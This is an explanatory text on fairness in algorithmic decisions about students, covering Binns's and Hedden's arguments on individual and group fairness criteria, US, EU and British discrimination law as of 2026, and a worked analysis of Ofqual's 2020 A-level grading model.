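Binns thinks the conflict between individual and group fairness rests on a misunderstanding. People usually associate individual fairness with consistency, or treating like cases alike, and group fairness with equality. But a university can't treat like cases alike until it has decided which similarities matter. Two applicants with the same exam score are alike if only the score matters. If one took the exam in a second language, the university might reasonably consider that applicant better qualified.

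To decide such cases, the university needs a view about which advantages and disadvantages should affect admission. An egalitarian can supply one. Someone who wants to equalise results between groups needs the same view to explain which gaps are unjust. Binns concludes that measures of group and individual fairness can express the same moral principles.

Binns illustrates this with a college where group A applicants have lower SAT scores and graduation rates than group B applicants. If the college attributes the gap to unjust disadvantages, and thinks they lowered group A's SAT scores by an average of 100 points, it can treat a group A applicant with a score of 1500 as similar to a group B applicant with 1600. It could also require equal selection rates. If it thinks the gap reflects free choices, such as how hard people studied, it can compare applicants by their actual scores, or require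 only that the scores be calibrated. The table follows Binns's own.

| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity metric using actual scores | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

On this account, the familiar conflict is between the individual measure in the first row and the group measure in the second, because they make different assumptions about the cause. These assumptions are close to the two that Friedler and colleagues described. A college that determined the cause could choose either measure in the matching row.

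The rows fit Case B fairly well, since the actual scores are calibrated and adding a point to every minority score equalises the selection rates. They would fit less well if the minority's scores were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Adding a point would still equalise the group averages, but the university would admit about 16% of the minority and 21% of the majority, because fewer minority applicants would have very high scores. The two measures in the second row would give different results, and the university would still have to choose between them.

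A university can also satisfy one measure in the first row without satisfying another, since it can have perfectly calibrated scores and still set a lower cutoff for the minority. Someone who wants a single cutoff because they believe the gap comes from personal choices has to argue for that cutoff separately.

A more serious problem is that an adjusted metric may only move the dispute, not settle it. Binns argues that a majority applicant who was refused with a score of 0.80, while a minority applicant got in with 0.10, has no grounds for complaint unless they reject the assumption behind the adjustment. But many applicants in that position would reject it, and the argument about who deserved the place would then become an argument about how many points to add.

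It can be just as hard to settle how much of a gap to attribute to injustice. The members of an admissions panel might all agree that unjust schooling explains part of the one-point gap. One member thinks it explains a quarter and would add 0.25 points to minority scores, which leads to 7 minority admissions. Another thinks it explains three-quarters, which leads to 15. Binns also mentions that a disadvantaged group might be better qualified than everyone else without the injustice. A member who took that view and added 1.2 points would admit about 25 minority applicants. Fleisher's objection that a metric already contains the moral judgement applies to all three adjustments.

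Suppose the panel has no idea what caused the gap and thinks it equally likely that all of it is unjust or that none of it is. It could add half a point, which would be wrong by half a point either way but would avoid an error of a full point. This may be a sensible compromise, but it fits neither row of the table, because it would produce unequal selection rates of about 10% and 22% and would still treat applicants with the same score differently.

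Knowing what caused the gap wouldn't end the disagreement either. Two people can agree that bad schools produced all of it but disagree about whether a university should make up for it when doing so disadvantages applicants who did nothing wrong. Havender could accept that explanation and still reject the adjustment, because he cares about who did the harm and who bears the burden of correcting it. Binns acknowledges that the question of how far a decision-maker should be responsible for correcting inequality is politically fraught, but his table has no row for this disagreement, which looks like a conflict of principle.

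Binns is still right that a university that begins by asking "individual or group?" is likely to choose a measure before it has thought about what went wrong. If it begins with the cause, it can look for evidence, such as whether students from bad schools catch up by the third year. It can also decide that nobody should use a model for the decision, an option Binns takes seriously.

### Judging a student by other students

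Binns thinks supporters of individual fairness undermine their own position if they appeal to the special value of judging people as individuals. That appeal rests on individual justice, the idea that institutions should judge each person on their own case, without generalising from others. Binns traces this idea to Aristotle, who said that some matters, including human behaviour, can't be judged rightly in general terms.

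No score can meet this standard. When the university gives an applicant with a score of 0.71 a 66% chance of passing, it is reporting how often earlier students with that score passed. A model that uses 40 facts instead of one still compares the applicant with other people, just a smaller set of them. An individually fair model gives the same result to everyone with the same facts, so Binns regards it as a kind of group generalisation in which each group consists of people with the same record.

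Adding a human reader makes a decision only somewhat more individual, because people also generalize from other cases. Suppose an applicant did badly on the test a week after a parent's death. An admissions officer who makes allowance for this is relying on a belief, drawn from other cases, about how grief usually affects people. But the officer can consider a fact that nobody thought to put into the model. A modest version of individual justice is therefore possible, in which students can add relevant facts and someone has to consider them.

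Considering each application individually takes a lot of time. If an officer spent half an hour on each of the 57,622 applications Virginia Tech received in one year, the reading would take about 28,800 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Officers would also disagree. One might forgive a bad result after a bereavement and another might not, so two similar applicants could get different decisions. A college that gives its staff more freedom to consider the particular case may therefore end up with less individual fairness.

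Individual justice is easier to achieve when the question is about the past. Nobody can yet observe whether an applicant will pass the first year, so a college has to rely on what happened to others. But a student accused of cheating either cheated or didn't, and the college can look at the student's drafts or ask the student to explain the essay. If it relies on a detector alone, it punishes the student because the essay resembles text from somewhere else, even though it could have looked for better evidence.

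### Hedden's coins

In 2021, the philosopher Brian Hedden raised a different objection to the group criteria. He argued that a prediction can violate nearly all of them and still be perfectly fair, so they can't be requirements of fairness.

In his example, people each receive a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and they are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Someone predicts heads for every coin labeled above 50% and tails for every coin labeled below 50%. Suppose each room has 20 people and the coins land heads exactly as often as expected.

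| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 | 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |

If heads counts as success, these predictions violate demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Yet it is hard to see how they wrong anyone, since the predictor used the best possible information about each coin, ignored the rooms and treated identical coins identically. Different base rates can't explain the gaps, because the two rooms have the same base rate. The predictions are still calibrated, because a coin marked 60% has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room. Hedden concluded that, of the usual criteria, only calibration might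 be necessary for fairness.

The most direct reply, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary, is that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. Its proponents accept that some systems can be fair without meeting the criteria, but think the criteria are still relevant and might be necessary for the fairness of some of the most common systems.

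In Hedden's example, the predictor can read a coin's chance off the coin itself, but a college has to estimate a student's chance from the records of other students. Those estimates may be worse for one group because the college has few records of that group or chose a test that works badly for it. Members of the group can then complain, as nobody in Hedden's rooms could, that they are being harmed by the university's failure to find a good predictor. Cole made this complaint on behalf of such applicants.

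Hedden's supporters could answer that the unfairness then lies in the poor test, and that the unequal rates are only a symptom. If so, an auditor who finds a gap in error rates should investigate its cause before calling the system unfair. But in 2023 another philosopher, David Gray Grant, defended a version of equalized odds as a requirement of fairness in its own right.

Others think Hedden conceded too much by exempting calibration from his criticism. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in ordinary hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration makes a decision unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Suppose 70% of the men whom an interviewer rates 4 out of 5 turn out to be good at the job, compared with 65% of the women. Most people wouldn't call the interviewer unfair on that basis alone.

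But employers seldom calculate such figures, so our intuitions about hiring may reflect ignorance of them more than approval. If the women rated 4 had instead succeeded 90% of the time, many of them would want to know why the interviewer hadn't rated them 5.

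## What the law requires and forbids

The law limits how an employer or university can respond to a gap between groups. It might measure the gap, try to narrow it by changing a rule for everyone, or enforce equality by treating members of different groups differently. In the United States, measuring a racial gap is generally lawful, but treating applicants differently by race to enforce equality in admissions is not. How far a college may go in changing rules for everyone to narrow a racial gap is in dispute. European and British law also restrict treating groups differently to enforce equality, but they put more pressure on a university to justify a gap.

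### Title VI and the individual applicant

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in institutions that receive federal funds, which include almost every US college. Title IX, a separate law, bans sex discrimination but exempts admissions at private undergraduate colleges.

Discrimination has two legal meanings. Intentional discrimination means treating someone differently because of race, even with good motives, so a university that used Cole's two cutoffs in Case B would be discriminating intentionally. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without sufficient justification. The single cutoff in Case B admits 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority, so it could be challenged for disparate impact where the law recognises such claims.

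In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, also prohibits practices that are neutral in form but discriminatory in operation. The Constitution sets a different standard, as the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* explains. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police had failed a test much more often than white applicants, but the Court held that unequal results without a discriminatory purpose did not violate the Constitution.

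In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI, like the Constitution, prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had written regulations against disparate impact, but the Court held that private individuals couldn't sue to enforce them. A student harmed by a neutral rule then depended on an agency to take up the case.

Two Supreme Court cases settled how a college may intentionally consider race in admissions. In *Bakke* (1978), a medical school in California had reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. Justice Powell's deciding opinion rejected the reserved places but let a university treat race as one "plus" in an applicant's file, as long as every applicant competed for every place. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court rejected the admissions systems that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had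 built on that idea. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a student "must be treated based on his or her experiences as an individual". Applicants can still describe how racism affected them, and a college can give them credit for the determination they showed, but not for their race itself.

Title VI is narrower than individual fairness. It forbids a college to treat students differently because of race, color or national origin, but doesn't require it to treat similar students alike in general. If a university admits applicants from poor districts with a 69 and everyone else with a 72, an applicant refused with a 70 has no obvious claim under Title VI, because the allowance depends on the district. The applicant would have a strong claim if the university had given the same three points for race.

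### Within-group scoring and the ban of 1991

The closest precedent for group-specific cutoffs comes from job tests. State employment agencies used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. About 30 agencies gave it to about 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

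Under the US Employment Service's system, agencies referred people in order of their percentile within their own group (black, Hispanic or everyone else). According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 could both receive a percentile score of 70 for the same family of jobs. Ranking people this way produces equal selection rates across the groups if the applicants resemble the people used to set the percentiles.

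In 1986 the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division called the practice unconstitutional, arguing that the government could prefer one race only as a last resort against persistent discrimination by a particular employer. Supporters replied that courts had already approved some adjustments. One court allowed each minority candidate 250 extra points on a promotion exam for the New York prison service, because the written test had underpredicted their performance.

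The government asked the National Academies, which advise it on science, to review the practice. Their committee illustrated the dispute with the example of 136 working carpenters. It used arbitrary cutoffs to classify them by whether they passed the test and whether they did the job well.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, good at the job | 60 | 8 |
| Passed the test, poor at the job | 9 | 5 |
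| Failed the test, good at the job | 11 | 8 |
| Failed the test, poor at the job | 11 | 24 |

Among those who passed, 13% of white carpenters and 38% of black carpenters were poor at the job, so the test seems to have favoured black carpenters. But it would have screened out 50% of the good black carpenters and only 15% of the good white ones. The numbers of carpenters are small, and supervisors' ratings could be biased, but the results show the same conflict between predictive parity and equal opportunity as Case B.

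The committee then estimated that if agencies referred 20% of majority applicants, they would refer only 4% of minority applicants when ranking everyone by raw score. With within-group scoring, they would refer 20% of minority applicants, and the correlation between scores and job performance would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. In 1989 the committee recommended keeping some score adjustment because the test misjudged able minority workers more often than able majority workers.

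One option added (1 − r²) × m to each minority score, where r is the correlation between scores and performance and m is the gap between the groups' average scores. The adjustment shrinks as the test predicts performance better. In Case B it would be 0.75 points, between Thorndike's allowance of 0.67 and Cole's of 0.83.

The committee also suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would see six, and nobody would lose a referral. That works when an employer can interview more people, but a university with 100 places can't admit 120.

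Secrecy made within-group scoring harder to defend. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), which attacks the practice, describes a Virginia job seeker who received a handout saying that a score of 50 meant doing better than 49% of people nationwide, but the score compared him only with people in his own group. The National Academies committee wanted to keep the adjustments, but it also called it deceptive not to tell applicants about them.

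Congress banned the practice in November 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), an employer or agency may not change people's results on employment tests, or hold them to different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The wording has no exception for a test known to underrate a group, so it rules out both a correction in Case A and an allowance in Case B. The next month the Labor Department told its programmes to stop adjusting GATB scores by race. It also barred agencies from basing referrals on the test alone, which reduced the test's influence on everyone's referrals.

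The same Act wrote disparate impact into the statute. If workers show that a test causes a racial gap, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the workers can win by identifying an acceptable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer can therefore be liable for a gap that it can't close by adjusting scores, so it has to find a better test or rely on the test less.

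The ban covers only employment. For race in college admissions, though, the 2023 decision leads to much the same result.

### Federal rules in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In the order, he argued that the law should treat people as individuals and that fear of liability pushes institutions to balance their numbers by race. He directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to begin removing this form of liability from their Title VI regulations.

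A Department of Justice (2025) rule that took effect on 10 December 2025 deleted a ban on methods that have the effect of discriminating. It also deleted a requirement that institutions which had discriminated in the past take affirmative action. The Department of Education (2026), whose regulations matter most to schools and colleges, followed on 24 July 2026. Nelson Mullins (2026), a law firm, reports that the health department issued a similar rule at the same time, and that neither department invited public comment first.

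This changes which student complaints the Education Department will act on. Suppose a college's AI-text detector falsely flags students from abroad four times as often as other students. Before July, those students could have asked the department to investigate the detector's impact by national origin. Now the department will act only if there is evidence that the college intended to discriminate, for example by keeping the detector because it flagged more students from abroad.

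The Department of Education defends the change by citing school discipline. It says earlier administrations found schools guilty solely because those schools had disciplined more minority students, although they had applied neutral rules even-handedly. Sixty civil rights and education organisations replied, in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), that the change would permit policies that disproportionately harm students of a particular race, color or national origin.

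The Department of Justice considered the objection that impact figures can expose hidden bias, and answered that investigators can still use them as evidence of intent. That helps where someone meant to discriminate, but not where a college bought a bad test in good faith. The department describes its enforcement of the old rules since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic", so the practical loss may be modest. But it doesn't track which of its cases involved impact alone, so the loss is hard to estimate.

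Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) point out in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that the Education Department's rule leaves in force state civil rights laws, Title VII and federal requirements to keep data. Illinois, for example, has let people sue state and local government bodies over disparate impact since 2003. Mitropoulos and Hildonen also thought a court challenge to the rule was likely.

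Colleges also have less official advice. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported in November that the withdrawn documents included advice for colleges on race-conscious admissions.

### Comparing applicants with similar marks

The government no longer treats unequal results as unlawful in themselves, but it is collecting more figures on them. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division until November 2026, told an audience at Harvard that she had opened over 100 investigations into universities and that dozens of universities now send data every quarter. The Harvard Crimson also reports that on 2 November a judge dismissed the department's lawsuit for Harvard's admissions records because the government hadn't met procedural requirements.

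In the 2023 case against the University of North Carolina, an expert for the challengers sorted applicants into ten bands by academic record. In the second-highest band, the university admitted 83% of black applicants, 58% of white applicants and 47% of Asian applicants. Different marks might explain a gap in overall admission rates, but they can explain much less of a gap within one band. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect more admissions data, and it proposed a survey that would break down applicants by race, sex and bands of marks.

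Like a test for differential item functioning, the method compares groups after matching their members on a score. It would easily detect Cole's rule in Case B, which, between its two cutoffs, admits every minority applicant and no majority applicants.

But wide bands can mislead. Suppose the university used the single cutoff of 0.71 and an investigator compared everyone who scored between 0 and 1. The university would have admitted 24% of the majority applicants in that band and 15% of the minority applicants, because the minority applicants tend to have lower scores. The university would look biased against the minority, even though it gave everyone with the same score the same decision.

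Matching on marks also leaves out everything else in the file. At Harvard's trial, the two sides' experts disagreed about whether to match applicants on a "personal rating" that admissions officers gave for qualities such as kindness and courage. Asian American applicants received lower ratings on average. Harvard's expert included the rating and found no significant penalty for being Asian American. The challengers' expert left it out, arguing that the rating was itself biased, and found a penalty. Whether the same records showed discrimination therefore depended on which applicants were treated as alike. The trial judge preferred Harvard's analysis, and the Supreme Court later ruled against Harvard without settling that dispute.

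AI could make such choices harder to see. In a letter dated 7 September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce requested a federal study of AI in admissions. The committee asked how colleges check that AI treats applicants "impartially", but didn't define the word. One college might answer by showing that it admits groups at equal rates, and another by showing that changing an applicant's name doesn't change the AI's score. The inquiry also covers scholarships and colleges' methods for identifying applicants who use AI themselves, including how well those methods work. The Government Accountability Office can report on this to Congress, but it can't order a college to change anything.

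### What a US college can do with its own figures

A college can't set separate cutoffs by race, even in Case A, where the test underrates minority applicants. Current law is therefore closest to Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualism. The college could still replace the test or give it less weight.

Using race as an input to an admissions model has the same problem, because two applicants who differ only in race could get different scores. It is also risky outside admissions. Wisconsin's dropout model used race to help flag students for support, and a student who missed out on tutoring as a result could object on similar grounds. The law is less clear about methods that use race only in training, to narrow the gap between groups, and then score each applicant without it. The finished model gives applicants with the same record the same score, but a challenger could argue that the college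 chose it for its racial results.

A similar argument failed in Virginia. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school, dropped its entrance test and guaranteed places to the top students at each local middle school. The share of offers that went to Asian American applicants fell from about 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court's ruling is encouraging for colleges that want to pursue equality by neutral means, but it binds courts in only a few states. The Attorney General's guidance of July 2025 also warned institutions against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race.

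Family background is a safer basis for an allowance if the college wants to help poor students for their own sake. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, simulated such an allowance with the test results of 6,377 Korean students. The top 10% by raw score all kept their places, and poorer students could earn extra places if a small correction raised their scores to the same cutoff. The rule barely changed who got in, adding only four to nine students depending on the size of the correction.

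Audits that only measure are lawful, and the government partly relies on them. Under the Justice Department's regulations, institutions should still have racial data available on who benefits from their programmes. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out a tension between the July 2025 guidance, which recommended evaluating the racial impact of neutral criteria, and the department's decision a few months later to stop treating that impact as unlawful.

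A college can create legal risk by how it responds to a gap in test results between groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, because the city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. That was an employment case, but a college would be wise to audit a test before anyone's place depends on it. If an audit finds a faulty question, the college should record what is wrong with the question as well as which group did badly on it.

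### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts four uses of AI in education in its high-risk category:

- deciding admission or assigning students to institutions
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing what level of education a student should receive
- monitoring students for cheating during tests

A detector that checks essays written at home doesn't clearly fall under the last of these, though it might fall under the second if it affects the mark. A tool that does only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting files, can be exempt from the category. That exemption doesn't cover tools that profile students, so most models that predict success from personal records should still fall within the category.

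The company that supplies a high-risk system must examine the system's data for bias, document how well it works for particular groups, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. A university that uses the system must assign trained staff to oversee it and tell students that it is being used on them. Public universities must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

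These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the date for systems used in education to 2 December 2027, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, so applicants can't yet rely on the duties in December 2026. The Act's ban on inferring students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

The Act doesn't specify which fairness measure to use. A supplier could document equal error rates or calibration, but the Act doesn't require either to be equal across groups. It does make fairness easier to measure by letting suppliers process sensitive data, such as race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they protect the data.

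The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but in most of these cases the student can ask for a human to review the decision. Having a human make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the rule could cover a university whose staff nearly always follow an admissions score, but probably not the US officers who were barely swayed by the scores they saw.

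Unlike Title VI, the EU's Race Equality Directive covers neutral rules in education that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. An institution has to show that such a rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Directive also lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage, so the scope for preferences depends partly on national law. That scope is probably limited, since in 2000 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex as professor over a better qualified one.

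### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A university discriminates directly if it treats an applicant worse because of race, and it can't justify this by its good results. Indirect discrimination is similar to disparate impact. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic such as race, sex or disability at a particular disadvantage, puts the person complaining at the same disadvantage, and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

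The Supreme Court explained the role of group figures in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a test before they could be promoted, and ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused a disadvantage, but not why it did. The employer could still defeat an individual's claim by showing that the person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as turning up late. A claimant therefore needs evidence about the group and a link to their own case.

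Under this test, a British university with the single cutoff in Case B would have to justify the gap in admission rates. It could show that scores predict results equally well for both groups. The claimants might reply that Cole's cutoffs would lead to only about one fewer pass among the 100 students admitted, but separate cutoffs by race would normally be direct discrimination, so they wouldn't give the university a lawful alternative. A better argument would be that a different test, or an allowance for applicants from poor schools, could reduce the gap with only slightly fewer passes. British universities already make lower offers on grounds like these.

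The Act permits positive action, meaning proportionate steps to help a group that is disadvantaged or under-represented. Extra tuition or outreach usually qualifies. An automatic lower cutoff for one race would be much harder to defend.

Under the public sector equality duty, public bodies must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers state schools, most universities and Ofqual, the regulator behind England's algorithmic exam grades in 2020. It concerns how they reach a decision and doesn't guarantee equal results. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. A university that buys an essay-scoring system and accepts the seller's assurances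 without checking them could lose a legal challenge for the same reason.

### Measuring, aiming and enforcing

The table applies to race, where the restrictions are usually strictest. "Aim" means changing a rule for everyone to improve the measure, and "enforce" means treating students differently by race to satisfy it. Some entries are predictions, because courts have rarely considered these measures by name.

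| Fairness measure | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Measure: yes. Aim: disputed. Enforce: no | Measure: yes, with safeguards for racial data. Aim: yes. Enforce: only as positive action under national law | Measure: yes, and the equality duty may require it. Aim: yes. Enforce: only as proportionate positive action |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity | Measure: yes. Aim: safest by improving the test. Enforce: no | As for demographic parity | As for demographic parity |
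| Calibration | Measure: yes. Aim: yes, with a better test. Enforce: no separate formula for each race | Measure and aim: yes. Enforce: doubtful | Measure and aim: yes. Enforce: doubtful |
| Differential item functioning | Measure: yes. Aim: yes, by fixing faulty questions for everyone. Enforce: no extra marks by race | Measure and aim: yes. Enforce: doubtful | Measure and aim: yes. Enforce: doubtful |
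| Individual fairness, with a metric that ignores race | Measure and aim: yes. Enforce: not needed, since the metric ignores race | Same, but the university may have to justify any gap between groups | Same, but the university may have to justify any gap between groups |
| Individual fairness, with scores adjusted by race | Measure: yes. Aim or enforce: no | Measure: yes. Aim or enforce: only as positive action under national law | Measure: yes. Aim or enforce: only as proportionate positive action |
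| Consistency score | Measure and aim: yes. Enforce: not needed, if race doesn't define the neighbours | Same | Same |
| Counterfactual fairness | Measure: yes. Aim: disputed. Enforce: no adjustment by race | Measure: yes, with safeguards. Aim: yes. Enforce: only as positive action under national law | Measure and aim: yes. Enforce: only as proportionate positive action |

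## Judging a finished case: England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. About 275,000 students were due to take A levels, the subject exams at 18 that decide most university places. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Universities usually make offers conditional on particular grades, so a student who falls one grade short can lose their place.

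The exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to produce about 718,000 A-level grades. The education secretary told it to keep the overall spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual's first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams (*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020), though nobody would ever observe those grades.

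### How Ofqual turned rankings into grades

For each subject, teachers supplied the grade they thought each student would have got and the student's rank within the school. Ofqual trusted the ranks more. In earlier studies, about a third of teachers' predicted grades were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low, but teachers were fairly good at putting their students in order. In 2020 they were generous again, giving an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 exams. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day.

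For most students, therefore, the model ignored the teacher's grade and used only the rank. It started from the school's results in the subject, usually over the previous three years, and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in their GCSEs, the exams at 16, than earlier students had. For each grade,

predicted share = past share + r × (expected share now − expected share then),

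where each share is the proportion of students who get that grade or better. The expected shares come from national figures on how students with similar GCSE results do at A level. The boards couldn't find GCSE results for everyone, so r is the proportion of students they could match, either this year or in the past, whichever was lower.

The exam boards then went down the school's ranking and gave out the predicted number of each grade. Finally, they placed all students on a common scale, with 100 marks to a grade, and adjusted the grade boundaries to bring national results into line with a national prediction.

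This makes little sense for a class of three, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the number of past students:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ students now + 0.5 ÷ past students).

Students in classes with a calculated size below 5 got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the exam boards used only the model, and in between they blended the two. A class of 3 with 9 past students had a size of 4.5, so its students got their teachers' grades. A class of 6 with 18 past students had a size of 9, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 60%.

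### A strong student in a class of 20

Maya, a hypothetical student, is ranked first of 20 in biology, and her work deserves an A. Over the previous three years, 60 students at her school took the subject and none got higher than a B. The boards can match 90% of this year's class to their GCSE results, and a higher share of the earlier students, so r is 0.9.

| Grade or better | Past share | Expected then | Expected now | Predicted share | Students out of 20 |
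|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| B | 15% | 22% | 26% | 18.6% | 4 |
| C | 55% | 52% | 57% | 59.5% | 12 |
| D | 80% | 79% | 82% | 82.7% | 17 |
| E | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95.9% | 19 |

The class is slightly stronger than earlier ones, so the predicted share of As rises from zero to 1.8%. But 1.8% of 20 students is 0.36, which rounds to zero, so Maya gets a B. She has 496 marks on the common scale, and an A starts at 500 unless the boards move the national boundary. With the same predicted shares in a class of 28, she would have got an A. The prediction also allows only 19 passes, so the student ranked last fails regardless of the quality of their work.

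Maya's own GCSE results count only towards her class's expected share of As. Nationally, 8% of students with results like this class's get an A, which would mean one or two As among the 20. The model predicts fewer, and Maya loses a grade, because 6% of the school's earlier students were expected to get an A and none did.

The same rank leads to a very different grade at another school. In Ofqual's example of a class of 35 at a school where 19% of past students got an A or A*, the student ranked eighth gets an A.

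### What the model did to the grades

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, and 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Many of these changes may have been corrections, since the teachers had been generous. Even after the changes, 27.6% of grades were A or A*, 2.4 percentage points more than in 2019.

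To test the model, Ofqual used it to predict the 2019 grades and compared them with the real ones. The model predicted 68% of history grades exactly, 61% of maths grades and 27% of Italian grades. The low accuracy in Italian matters less because 86% of the schools that entered students for it had classes small enough to receive their teachers' grades. The maths result is more worrying because, at that rate, about 34,000 of the 87,000 maths grades in 2020 would have been wrong, although mostly by only one grade. The test also assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, so the real accuracy was probably lower.

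Ofqual replied that ordinary exam marking is about as unreliable as the model, judging by how often an examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. But a student can have an exam script marked again. The model's errors were also partly predictable, since its grades tended to be too low for unusually strong students at schools with weak results and too high for unusually weak students at schools with strong results.

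The change in top grades differed by type of school.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Critics focused on the first and last rows. The contrast between private schools and comprehensives is weaker than it seems, because the number of top grades rose by about a tenth in both. The colleges, however, did badly on both measures.

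Ofqual said that such differences occur in a normal year, but the small-class exception probably explains much of the pattern. Colleges tend to have large classes, and private schools often have small ones. The exception clearly affected some subjects more than others. In music, where 69% of schools had classes small enough to receive their teachers' grades, the share of A and A* grades rose by 16.5 percentage points. In psychology, where only 8% of schools had such small classes, it rose by 0.5 points.

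### Which group criteria the grades met

Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. It wanted the model to neither widen nor narrow them. The table gives the share of A and A* grades in 30 subjects, not including maths.

| Group | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 26.2% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Boys | 24.9% | 23.4% | 23.6% |
| White | 25.7% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
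| Black | 17.3% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| Asian | 22.8% | 21.1% | 22.0% |
| Most deprived third | 21.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Least deprived third | 28.7% | 27.6% | 28.3% |
| Eligible for free school meals | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Not eligible | 25.3% | 24.2% | 25.1% |

By that standard the model did well. The gap between the most and least deprived thirds narrowed slightly. The gap for students on free school meals, who come from poor families, widened from 6.1 to 7.1 points, but it had been 6.7 in 2018. Ofqual also compared richer and poorer students with similar GCSE results and found changes similar in size to those between 2018 and 2019. This is good evidence against the claim that the model marked down bright poor students as a group.

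The result for sex is harder to dismiss. Boys got grades 0.16 of a grade higher than girls with similar GCSE results and backgrounds in 2018, and 0.11 higher in 2019. In 2020 this lead disappeared. Ofqual saw this as the continuation of a trend, but the fall in 2020 was more than twice as large as the one before. We can't tell from these figures whether teachers ranked girls higher than the exams would have or boys were really falling behind.

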